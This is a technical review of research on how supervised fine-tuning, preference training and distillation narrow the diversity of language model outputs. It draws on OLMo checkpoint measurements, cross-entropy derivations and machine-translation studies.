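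Intermediate checkpoints were public for two of the five, OLMo and OLMo 2. Diversity fell at SFT and again at DPO. The final stage of OLMo 2, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, had little effect. The main evidence that DPO caused most of the loss is that two measures taken over all prompts together fell much further at DPO than at SFT. One of these measures is recall, the share of human stories that lie close to at least one generated story in embedding space.

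The prompts probably make all the losses in diversity look smaller. Base models often failed to write a story at all, so Peeperkorn and colleagues began each of the 50 samples with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. This kept the base models on task, but it also gave every checkpoint 50 different openings, which hid any tendency of a tuned model to begin with the same scene every time.

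Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave their models far more text to work from. They cut human stories at 40, 60, 80 or 90 percent of their length and had four 32-billion-parameter OLMo checkpoints continue them five times from each cut. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker* and smaller sets from a writing workshop and a public website. One measure was the variance of style embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture how a text is written rather than what it is about.

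| Checkpoint | Style variance across stories (human = 1) | Style variance among continuations of one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.03 | 1 |
| SFT | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DPO and final | 0.49 and 0.52 | 0.37 to 0.43 |

In the same four checkpoints, whether SFT or DPO reduces diversity more depends on the measure. SFT accounts for about 94 percent of the total fall in diversity across stories, but less than a third of the fall among continuations of one opening, where nearly all the rest came at DPO. The two stages account for about equal shares of the change in how unevenly a story moves from topic to topic.

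The base model was erratic, with six times the style variance of published fiction across stories, so losing most of that excess may be an improvement. SFT brought the variance to slightly below the human level. DPO then cut it to about half the human level, which is harder to defend as an improvement. Emotional content also overshot the human level by the end of training. About 20 percent of sentences in the human continuations expressed conflict, compared with 47 percent for the base model and 7.5 percent for the final one.

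The base model was prompted with the raw story and the SFT model with an instruction inside a chat template, so Li and colleagues treat the difference between them as the joint effect of training and format. The SFT and DPO checkpoints both used the template, so the evidence against DPO is cleaner than the evidence about SFT.

### Two training lines from one base model

Olmo 3 allows a comparison that the older families did not, because its developers applied the same sequence of methods to one base model with different data. Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 of its 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 15 tasks.

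The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data is about 2.3 million responses from two reasoning models used as teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly. Their roughly 2.2 million SFT examples contain no reasoning traces and come from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six other models, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

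The next table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT accounted for essentially all of the narrowing in the Think line. This is the clearest case on record of a model losing most of its measured diversity before any training on preferences or rewards. Karouzos and colleagues contrast this result with that of Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that SFT had little effect. They suggest that the effect depends on how broad the SFT data is.

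They describe the Instruct line as one that narrows at DPO. That is true of some tasks, but the average loss at SFT was still the larger of the two, and so was the loss on nine of the fifteen tasks. The averages conceal a sharp split:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | −37 | −44 |
| Algebra problems | −63 | +5 | −10 | −42 |
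| Questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | −8 | −48 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Conversations on values and contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Varied requests from real users (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |

In both lines, SFT removed about half or more of the base model's diversity on stories, contested topics and general requests, and DPO removed little more. In the Instruct line, DPO was the main cause of the loss on algebra, geometry, news summaries, TruthfulQA and predicting program output. The Instruct line's lower average is therefore no reassurance to a developer who cares about open-ended writing.

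The Instruct model started SFT from the Think model, which had already finished SFT, so its figure of 38 percent is the combined result of two rounds. On most tasks, the second round restored some of the variety that the first had removed, with a median recovery of 40 percent. Nobody knows what the Instruct data would have done to a fresh base model, so the difference between 62 and 38 percent can't establish that having more teachers preserves diversity. Karouzos and colleagues lean toward that explanation and advise against distilling from only one or two models when diversity matters. Their advice may well be right, but it needs evidence from a different comparison.

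The data also differed in more than the number of teachers. One set had long reasoning traces and came from reasoning models. The other had no such traces, came largely from general chat models, and included examples of calling software functions. Any of these differences could affect how varied the final answers are. The DPO data differed too, since the Instruct line added multi-turn conversations and extra comparisons judged by GPT models.

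RL-Zero's 93 percent doesn't prove that reinforcement learning preserves diversity and that SFT reduces it. Most of the RL-Zero models had hardly improved on the base model, and a checkpoint that has barely changed will keep its diversity whatever method trained it. These models solved between 50 and 61 percent of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, against 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished Think model. A judge comparing their stories with the base model's chose each about half the time.

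One RL-Zero model did learn substantially, solving about 66 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval after longer training on code. Overall, its programs were about as spread out as the base model's, with an embedding distance of 0.44 against 0.41, but its correct programs were less spread out, at 0.07 against 0.12. This is weak evidence because the two models solved different sets of problems, but it suggests that reinforcement learning also narrows a model's output once the model has learned the task.

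Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning format was making the Think models' answers similar. They made the models answer without reasoning first and reported that diversity did not recover. Their scores support this for most tasks, but not for summarization. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the embedding distance of the Think model after SFT rose from 0.083 to 0.249 once it stopped reasoning, close to the base model's 0.279. Its win rate against the reference summaries fell from 97 to 56 percent, so part of the recovered variety may be bad summaries. Still, the claim that the narrowing comes from the weights and not at all from the format is too strong for that task.

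### Removed errors and lost answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of output diversity due to fewer mistakes from the loss due to correct answers becoming more alike. The second accounted for 83 percent of the loss on following formatting instructions, 57 to 64 percent on math, 38 percent on MBPP (a set of basic Python problems), and less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

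Those shares describe the overall effect of training. The scores for the two SFT checkpoints show the part that matters here:

| Task | Answers scored | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | All | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| | Correct | 0.135 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Algebra problems | All | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 |
| | Correct | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.110 |
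| Formatting instructions | All | 0.349 | 0.191 | 0.172 |
| | Correct | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.171 |
| Basic Python problems | All | 0.291 | 0.081 | 0.111 |
| | Correct | 0.196 | 0.058 | 0.098 |

Among correct answers to the grade-school problems, embedding distance fell by more than half in the Think line, from 0.135 to 0.060, which the removal of errors can't explain. In the Instruct line, it fell by about a quarter. On HumanEval, by contrast, nearly all the variety the Instruct model lost after SFT had been in programs that didn't work. The spread of its programs fell by 73 percent overall, but by only 11 percent among correct ones.

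These figures have the usual bias toward problems that are easy for the base model, and they don't measure whether the lost variety was useful. Two correct solutions to a school math problem may differ only in how they explain the same steps.

For math, pass@16 is a more practical measure. With sixteen attempts, the base model solved 76 percent of the algebra problems, the Think model after SFT solved 79 percent and the Instruct model after SFT solved 83 percent. Both SFT checkpoints also beat the base model on geometry. So on these tasks, SFT reduced the spread of answers without reducing the number of problems the models could solve in sixteen attempts, although Dang and colleagues found that SFT lowered pass@k on reasoning problems. On TruthfulQA, the base model did better than both SFT checkpoints. It gave at least one correct answer to 28.5 percent of the questions, compared with 21.5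 percent for Think and 24 percent for Instruct.

Stories and contested topics have no answer key, so no equivalent split is possible. SFT narrowed both lines heavily on these tasks, which are also where a missing answer is most likely to be a real loss.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how losses are measured. Expressing them as a percentage of the base model's diversity understates the effect of later stages, which have less left to remove. If two stages each remove half of the diversity that reaches them, the first appears to remove 50 percent and the second only 25. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37 percent. In the Think line, it removed 4 of 38, or 11 percent. The share DPO removed was therefore about three times as large in the Instruct line, rather than six times as the raw figures suggest.

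Karouzos and colleagues suggest an explanation for the remaining difference. DPO learns from the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response. If a model has already narrowed so far that both responses are close to its usual answer, the contrast is small and DPO changes little. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the two lines had different DPO data.

Peeperkorn and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues reached conflicting results on the same kind of task, story writing. Both drew their prompts from the same Reddit collection, and both tested models from the OLMo family. One group found that DPO caused most of the loss of diversity, while the other found that SFT removed about half the diversity and DPO less than a tenth. The models and their training data were of different generations, which may fully explain the conflict. But the two groups also set up the task differently.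 Karouzos and colleagues scored stories that the models wrote from the prompt, whereas Peeperkorn and colleagues supplied the first words of a different human story each time.

The supplied openings could matter a good deal. If SFT mainly teaches a model a habitual way to begin, such as a favorite setting or a stock first scene, then giving it an opening hides that effect and shows only the narrowing in how it continues. Li and colleagues supplied at least 40 percent of each story and also found that, for a given opening, SFT had a small effect and DPO a large one. No one has tested this explanation directly. Sampling from the same checkpoints with and without openings would do so and take little compute.

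These studies also differ in who or what wrote the training responses. SFT seemed to reduce diversity less than RLHF when people had written the summaries, but looked no different from RLHF when text-davinci-003 had written the responses. SFT on Alpaca, whose responses also came from text-davinci-003, reduced diversity in nearly every model. The largest loss at the SFT stage occurred when two reasoning models had written the responses. This pattern is consistent with students learning low diversity from their teachers, but each comparison also changed the task, the starting checkpoint or the measure.

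The developer's decision depends on where training will stop. Both Olmo 3 lines finished with between 34 and 38 percent of the base model's embedding distance, even though one had kept much more than the other after SFT. Variety that survives SFT can still disappear during DPO, so a developer who plans preference training should judge the SFT data by the final checkpoint as well as the SFT checkpoint. A developer who will release the SFT checkpoint has more to gain from changing the responses or the loss. None of these studies included the experiment needed to choose between those two changes, which would train several copies of one base model on the same prompts with the same loss and vary only the writer of the responses.

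## Why training on one response per prompt can sharpen a model

Most SFT datasets give each prompt a single response, even when the prompt has many good answers. This is a common explanation for why SFT narrows a model's outputs. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) makes a strong version of the claim, that cross-entropy quickly drives the model onto the one path in the data and diversity collapses. If this happened with every such dataset, finding better writers for the responses wouldn't help, and a developer would have to change the loss. But the paper's experiments don't test the claim, because they compare several losses with one another and start from models that already follow instructions. There is also a simple argument that the claim can't be true in general.

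### When single answers preserve the spread

Suppose 1,000 parents ask which instrument a seven-year-old should learn first, each in slightly different words, and a different careful writer answers each parent once. About 500 answers will be piano, 300 ukulele and 200 recorder. Let p with subscript i be the share of each answer in the data. If the model treats all the prompts alike and gives answer i the probability q with subscript i, its average loss is again the entropy of the data plus the forward KL:

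$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

Only the KL depends on the model, and it can't fall below zero, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z:

$$-D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \le \sum_i p_i \left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = 0$$

The two sides are equal only if q matches p for every answer. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives piano a probability of 0.5, ukulele 0.3 and recorder 0.2, even though each prompt had only one answer. A model that always recommended piano would have an infinite loss.

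Training on one response per prompt does no harm here because the other 999 prompts supply the alternatives. Li and colleagues, who blame cross-entropy for the loss of diversity, accept this argument for unlimited data but object that SFT datasets are too small and cover too little for it to hold.

### What one training step does

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The token in the training data at a given position is the label. If i is the label and η is the step size, one step of gradient descent directly on the logits changes them by

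$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(1 - q_i) \qquad\qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\, q_j \quad (j \ne i)$$

Li and colleagues use an example with four tokens at probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with the third as the label. A step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. (Their breakdown of this result has a misprint: the 0.4 taken from token 1 should go to token 3, not token 4.) Repeating the step with the same label gives:

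| Steps | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (label) | Token 4 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.217 | 0.434 | 0.088 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.165 | 0.143 | 0.626 | 0.066 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.736 | 0.050 | 0.85 |

Entropy hardly changes at first, because the label starts out less likely than two other tokens and has to overtake them. Entropy then falls quickly. Token 1, initially the most likely token, loses 72 percent of its probability in three steps, while token 4 loses half.

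Li and colleagues object that this process lowers the probability of every alternative, even sensible ones. If the text is "I like coffee", training on "coffee" makes "tea" less likely after "I like". They also object that training keeps raising the label's logit until the label's probability is 1. The increases do get smaller as that probability rises, though. In this four-token example, it would take about 75 steps to bring the combined probability of the other three tokens below 1 percent.

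The table repeats one label, however, and a dataset with many writers doesn't. If the labels arrive in proportions p, the average change in the logit of any answer j is

$$p_j(1 - q_j) - (1 - p_j)\,q_j = p_j - q_j$$

times the step size. For a model that already has the careful writers' proportions, this is zero. Half the examples raise piano's logit by 0.5 and the other half lower it by 0.5. For the narrowed model, with 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the average step lowers piano by 0.40 and raises ukulele by 0.22 and recorder by 0.18. Cross-entropy would make that model more varied.

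A single training step that sharpens the distribution is therefore weak evidence that the loss function causes collapse. Repeated steps collapse the distribution only if the dataset lacks examples that push the other way, or if the model doesn't generalize from those examples to the prompt in question.

### When the model can tell the prompts apart

Real prompts differ, and a large model can use the differences. One parent mentions a small apartment, another has a daughter named Ruth. If the model can give every prompt its own distribution, the training loss splits into one separate term per prompt:

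$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln q^{(n)}(y_n)$$

Here y_n is the response to prompt n. Each term is zero when the model gives that response all the probability. The lowest possible average loss is now 0 instead of 1.03, and a model that reaches it has no diversity on any training prompt, because it has memorized which answer each parent got. It still recommends piano to half the parents and recorder to a fifth of them, so a diversity score computed across prompts would not show this lack of diversity.

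Long responses make memorization easier, even when many writers answer the same prompt. If 1,000 writers answer it and each token is a choice between two equally likely words, there are 1,024 possible openings after ten tokens, or about one per writer. Most openings in the data then have only one continuation, so the model minimizes the loss on them by putting all its probability on a single token at each later position. It can keep alternatives there only by using what it learned from other text.

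Many of those positions have no alternatives worth keeping. Chen and colleagues looked at the probabilities a model gave to the tokens of math solutions and found it most confident on fixed connecting words, structural tokens and specific terms. High confidence does harm only at the less common positions where a solution or story could go another way.

A second set of responses to the same prompts can reveal memorization. Suppose a model gives the remembered answer a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. Its average loss on the training data is 0.02. If new careful writers answer the same prompts, they'll agree with the first writers only 38 percent of the time, and the model's average loss on their answers will be 2.86. A model that gave each answer the right probability would have an average loss of 1.03 on both sets.

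Full memorization usually takes many passes over the data, so partial memorization is the more realistic concern. Ren and Sutherland (2024) observed something similar in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompt-response pairs. After every 100 examples, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

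The reference responses became steadily more likely, with their average log-probability rising from about −130 to −90 over eight passes in one experiment. ChatGPT's rephrasings of those responses became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, as did the responses that human raters had liked less. Responses whose words were randomly shuffled became less likely from the start.

Ren and Sutherland explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. Learning a response also makes similar responses more likely, but because probabilities sum to one, everything else becomes less likely. As the model fits the reference response better, the updates shrink and raise the probability of similar text less, so the losses begin to outweigh the gains. If the model had mainly learned what the response meant, its paraphrases should have kept their gains, so the pattern suggests that later training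 taught the model the exact wording.

That doesn't yet measure lost diversity. A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, so the probability could have moved to paraphrases that nobody tracked. The researchers also didn't sample answers from the models and score how varied the answers were.

### Confidence on new prompts

Memorizing training prompts would matter little if it had no effect on other prompts, since users rarely send a prompt from the training set. Ren and Sutherland give a formula for the effect of one training step on the model's predictions for another prompt. After a step on prompt u with response y, the log-probabilities for prompt o change by approximately

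$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

G is the difference between the model's prediction and the label, as in the four-token example. K measures how strongly an update for one input moves the logits for another, and is large for inputs the model treats as similar. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. In their demonstration with handwritten digits, training on images of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike.

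This spillover lets the model pool answers from different parents, so it isn't harmful in itself. If examples with piano, ukulele and recorder all affect a new parent's prompt equally, their effects balance out. Spillover makes the model's answers less diverse when the examples that affect a new prompt mostly contain the same answer, or when training makes the model more confident about everything.

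Linear models show how general confidence can grow. A linear classifier multiplies the features of an input by a set of weights, adds the results to get a score s, and gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The training data is separable if some set of weights gives every training example a positive score. Doubling those weights doubles every score and lowers the training loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite weights reach the minimum. Dang and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on such data makes the weights grow without limit and pushes the probabilities to 0 or 1.

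The next table shows the effect on a training example with a score of 1 and an unseen example that the classifier gets wrong, with a score of −0.5.

| Weights | Training example, chance of right answer | Unseen example, chance of right answer | Unseen example, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| Doubled | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Five times larger | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

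The classifier's most likely answer never changes, so a test that takes only that answer would find no difference. Repeated sampling gets much worse.

A model with enough weights can separate almost any training data, even data without clear right answers. For example, a linear model with at least as many weights as training examples can fit any set of labels, provided the inputs are linearly independent. Such a model could fit random disagreement between writers as if it were a real pattern and become confident about it.

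Dang and colleagues ran a simulation with 1,000-dimensional inputs and 400 test examples. After the classifier had separated its training data, its weights kept growing and its success rates on the test examples drifted toward 0 and 1. Pass@1 kept improving while pass@k fell. Such overconfidence is common in modern neural networks, even though their log-likelihood objective is statistically sound, as *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) notes.

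Dang and colleagues say only that something similar is likely in language models, but their measurements fit the idea. At different points in SFT, they sampled 100 solutions to each unseen grade-school math problem from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. At later checkpoints, the solutions had fewer distinct final answers and sequences of arithmetic, and were more similar in meaning. Training solutions with little variety could produce the same trend, so it doesn't establish overconfidence as the cause.

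Ren and Sutherland compared training prompts with unseen ones, and their results suggest that the effect carries over only partly to unseen prompts. The two sets of probability curves differed most for the reference response, which rose most on the training prompts, and less for the rephrasings. Spillover also depended on style. Training on ChatGPT's rephrasings raised the probability of other ChatGPT text more than that of the original responses, even when that text had little in common with the rephrasings in meaning.

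Confidence left over from SFT may also contribute to some of the narrowing seen during preference training with DPO. DPO lowers the probability of a rejected response, and Ren and Sutherland show that when that response is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whatever was already most likely. The longer they ran SFT beforehand, the faster the other responses lost probability during DPO.

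### Rare answers and forgotten ones

The two causes that Klypa and Cherednichenko propose, neglect of rare patterns and forgetting, don't require the model to memorize a single prompt.

Small datasets miss rare answers by chance. If 1 percent of writers would recommend the accordion, there is a 37 percent chance that it never appears in 100 responses. Small samples also tend to look less varied than their source. Across samples of ten answers from the careful writers, the entropy of the observed proportions averages about 0.1 nats below the true value of 1.03.

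Even when a rare answer is in the data, the model may learn it slowly. An answer's logit changes by p − q per unit step on average, which can't exceed the answer's share p. An answer with a share of 50 percent can gain up to 0.5 per step, while one with a share of 1 percent can gain at most 0.01. Suppose the accordion's proper share is 1 percent, and the base model gives it a hundredth of that but has the other answers about right. The accordion's log-probability then has to rise by 4.6, which takes more than 460 steps on average. A short training run will end long before that, after the model has learned the common answers. This problem doesn't arise if the base model already recommends the accordion often enough.

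Forgetting affects answers that the base model did give. When the fine-tuning data doesn't cover a kind of prompt, no examples preserve the old alternatives, and updates made for other prompts can change their probabilities. Li and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters lost an average of 1.5 points across six standard benchmarks after SFT with cross-entropy. Such scores measure lost knowledge, but a model can keep its knowledge while losing variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared several loss functions that led to widely different levels of output diversity, and most left accuracy on two factual benchmarks nearly the same.

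Ren and Sutherland's experiment comes closer to a direct test. They recorded each model's answers before fine-tuning and tracked the probability of those answers during SFT. It fell faster than the probability of the rephrased reference responses. But a base model's answers are often poor, and fine-tuning should make poor answers less likely. Ren and Sutherland didn't separate the good answers from the poor ones.

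The evidence for neglect of rare patterns is weaker still. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested one loss meant to give rare patterns more weight and another meant to reduce forgetting, and both produced more varied models than cross-entropy did. They take this as evidence that neglect of rare patterns and forgetting both reduce diversity. But both losses also train the model less strongly on tokens it already predicts well, which would limit overconfidence or memorization too.

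The size of the effect is also uncertain. Li and colleagues compared the Llama base model with its version after SFT on 61,135 examples, drawing 32 answers to each of 100 questions. Their three diversity scores fell by only 2 to 3 percent, but Klypa and Cherednichenko saw overlap between stories roughly double in most of their models. Part of the gap may be explained by the five worked examples in Li and colleagues' base model prompt, which they acknowledge restrict its output slightly. The two groups' main comparisons also used different training data.

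### Translation models that spread too widely

The best evidence against the strong claim comes from machine translation. A sentence usually has several good translations, but the training data typically contains only one of them. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on such data with ordinary cross-entropy spread their probabilities too widely instead of narrowing them.

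To measure this, they asked ten people to translate each of 500 sentences and computed the BLEU overlap between pairs of human translations, where lower overlap means more variety. They did the same for pairs of random samples from the models.

| | Two human translations | Two model samples |
|---|---|---|
| English to French | 44.5 | 28.6 |
| English to German | 32.1 | 24.2 |

Much of the extra variety was bad. For French, they compared 200 random samples per sentence with 200 translations from beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs. Scored against the closest human translation, the samples averaged 39.1 BLEU and the beam-search translations 56.4. But the samples matched more of the ten human translations, 7.4 on average compared with 5.0 for beam search. The lack of variety that people complained about in translation systems came from beam search, which favors common wordings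 even if the model can produce others.

Two further checks resemble the instrument example. In one, Ott and colleagues replaced certain words throughout the training data with one of two substitutes, chosen at random at a fixed rate. Random samples from the trained model used the substitutes at nearly the same rate. In the other, they found a sentence that appeared almost 800 times in the data with 36 different translations, and the model's probabilities closely matched the proportions of those translations. As the theory predicts, training with cross-entropy can reproduce the spread of answers when the data contains many examples of the same choice.

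The results also fit the theory's prediction about rare patterns. Word frequencies in the samples were close to those in the data, except that the model used extremely rare words too little. In beam-search output, the shortfall for the rarest group of words was nearly 1.5 percent for a German model trained on a small dataset and 0.4 percent for a French model trained on about 100 times as much data. Beam search accounts for some of the shortfall, but both models used it, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

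These models differ from a fine-tuned chat model in ways that probably explain the opposite result. The French model was trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs, nearly 600 times as many examples as Li and colleagues used for SFT. It hardly memorized them, since its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) was 2.54 on the training data and 2.56 on new sentences. It also had no pretraining to forget. A model with random weights spreads its probability over nearly every possible token, so imperfect training tends to leave the probability too spread out. SFT starts from a model that already strongly favors some outputs over others.

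Ott and colleagues suspect a different cause for the excess spread, though they didn't test it. They suggest that a neural network's output changes smoothly, so the network can't give one translation a high probability without also raising the probability of similar ones. Whatever the cause, training with cross-entropy on single responses doesn't always narrow a model's output distribution. The effect depends on the amount of data, the starting model and how much the model memorizes.

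### Telling the causes apart

When a checkpoint's outputs have become less diverse, a developer can test for three causes: a narrow target, memorization and forgetting. The target is narrow when the people or models that wrote the training responses would give similar answers each time they answered the same prompt.

| Cause | Test | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow target | Sample repeatedly from the source of the responses, using the same prompts, and score its diversity like the model's | The source is about as narrow as the tuned model |
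| Memorization | Get new responses from the same source to some of the training prompts, and measure the model's loss on old and new responses | The loss is much higher on the new responses |
| Forgetting | Collect good answers from the base model to prompts unlike the training data, and look for them in the tuned model's samples | Whole kinds of good answer have disappeared |

The instrument example shows how the first two differ. If the source has the narrowed model's proportions, a student that copies it perfectly has an average loss of 0.38 on both the training responses and new ones. A student that memorized the careful writers' answers has a loss of 0.02 on the training responses and 2.86 on new ones. Both students look narrow in repeated samples, but correcting the first requires different training responses, while fewer passes over the data may correct the second.

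A similar check detects overconfidence on prompts outside the training set. The developer collects the original source's responses to new prompts and computes the model's loss on them at several temperatures. If a temperature above 1 gives the lowest loss, the model is more confident than its source. For the narrowed model and the careful writers, a temperature of about 4.4 would lower the loss from 1.59 to 1.03. For a faithful copy of the narrow source, the best temperature would be 1. The check is useful even though raising the sampling temperature is a poor way to fix the problem.

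The test for forgetting needs the most care. When fine-tuning only removes text that isn't an answer, every good answer should become more likely. In the original example, the base model put 40 percent of its probability on such text, so each instrument's probability should rise by two thirds. If an instrument's probability stays the same, its share of the answers has fallen. For long answers, the probability of the exact text is a poor guide, because fine-tuning also changes style. Ren and Sutherland found that rephrasings that kept the original format usually stayed more likely than those that kept the original meaning. It is safer to sort the samples by content and count which kinds of answer remain.

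More than one cause can reduce diversity, so it makes sense to sample the source first. Suppose the good answers to the same prompts have a diversity equivalent to 2.8 distinct answers for the base model, 2.0 for the source and 1.5 for the tuned model. Copying the source perfectly would account for 0.8 of the 1.3 lost. The remaining 0.5 must come from something else, such as memorization, overconfidence or forgetting.

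## Choosing who writes the responses: people, one aligned teacher or several

Sampling the source of the responses may show that it is nearly as narrow as the tuned model. The developer then needs different responses and has to decide who should write them, because even a student that matched the source perfectly would be just as narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports consistent results from experiments on survey answers and computer programs, where SFT could move a model's diversity toward that of the target data whether the model started out too narrow or too varied.

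### How collecting the responses narrows them

The text a developer collects from a teacher can be much less varied than the range of answers the teacher can give. Suppose a teacher gives each answer to the instrument question as often as the careful writers do. The table shows what a perfect student would learn under four ways of collecting the teacher's answers.

| Method | Piano | Ukulele | Recorder | Entropy (nats) |
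|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Best-rated of four drafts | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.24 |
| Greedy decoding (always the most likely token) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 reduces diversity only a little here, but filtering reduces it a lot. The third row assumes a grader that rates piano slightly above ukulele and ukulele slightly above recorder. The grader then picks piano whenever it appears among the four drafts, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁴, or 0.94. Even a tiny preference has this effect if it is consistent. A developer who throws out the bad drafts and picks at random among the good ones would keep the original proportions.

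An aligned teacher is often narrower already, and it loses more diversity under the same settings. At a temperature of 0.7, the narrowed teacher's probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become about 0.97, 0.03 and 0.004. Some developers also sample only from the most likely answers that together make up 90 percent of the probability. All three of the careful writers' answers then remain possible, but the narrowed teacher always answers "piano".

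The sharpening also compounds. If the student learns from text sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and users then sample the student at 0.7, the careful writers' proportions become 0.66, 0.23 and 0.10.

In principle, a base model could be a better teacher for variety. The base model in the original example puts 40 percent of its probability on text that isn't an answer. If the developer discards that text, the remaining answers have exactly the same proportions as the careful writers' answers, and the model has to generate about 1.7 drafts for each one kept. Real base models also write many weak answers, so the grader has to be stricter, and a stricter grader may reintroduce its own biases.

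### What distillation did in translation

Machine translation researchers trained student models on a teacher's top output years before chat models existed. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a large English-to-German model on 4 million sentence pairs. They had it translate the English training sentences with beam search, then trained a smaller student on those translations instead of the human ones.

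With greedy decoding, the student's BLEU score rose from 14.7 to 18.9, above the teacher's greedy score of 17.7. The student also became far more concentrated, giving its greedy translation 16.9 percent of its probability on average, compared with 0.9 percent for the same model trained on human translations and 1.3 percent for the teacher. It was narrower than its teacher because it was trained on only the teacher's top choice for each sentence. Its perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so it had become worse at predicting how people translate.

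Kim and Rush thought the method worked because a small student no longer had to use its capacity to model the whole range of possible translations. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019) tested a similar idea on models that produce all the words of a translation at once. Such a model can't coordinate its words, so if the data contains several good translations of a sentence, it tends to mix those translations.

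To make the alternatives easy to see, they paired each English sentence with its German, Spanish and French translations and gave the model no sign of which language to use. They then measured how uncertain the translation of each English word was, as an entropy:

| Training data | Entropy |
|---|---|
| All three human translations of each sentence | 3.67 |
| One human translation, in a randomly chosen language | 3.30 |
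| One translation by an ordinary model trained on all three | 2.64 |
| Human translations into German only | 3.12 |
| Human translations into French only | 2.89 |
| Human translations into Spanish only | 2.81 |

The second and third rows both have one response per prompt, so the number of responses can't explain the gap between them. The teacher's choices were more regular than random ones. Although the teacher could use three languages, its text had lower entropy than even human translations into Spanish alone.

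*How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) later found that, in German-to-English translation, distillation made student models more confident mainly because the distilled data had a smaller variety of words. This smaller variety may not be the only reason distillation improves quality, since *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) treats the teacher's translations as additional training data.

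Those students were trained partly to lose alternatives. A chat model benefits less from losing them because it writes one token at a time and can stick with the answer it has started. Its users may also want the alternatives.

### What students copy from assistants

Developers of open chat models began using distillation in 2023. The usual early examples are Alpaca, whose developers collected responses from text-davinci-003, and Vicuna. Developers had only the text produced by the commercial assistants they used as teachers, not the underlying probabilities. These teachers were already aligned, and the developers had no control over their training.

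In one experiment, a student model quickly picked up habits that the task didn't require. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 200 customer-service sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such tasks require some software tool calls, such as cancelling a reservation, and leave others optional, such as looking up the reservation first to double-check it. The researchers built a similarity score from these optional calls, the order of calls and the reuse of earlier results.

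The student's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. A cruder similarity score that also counted required steps rose by about the same amount for both models, as it would if the student had simply become better at the job. So the student copied Claude's particular way of working as well as its competence.

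This is good evidence that students inherit a teacher's habits, though it comes from one student and one teacher. It doesn't measure narrowing, because a student can become more like its teacher on average and still vary just as much from one attempt to the next.

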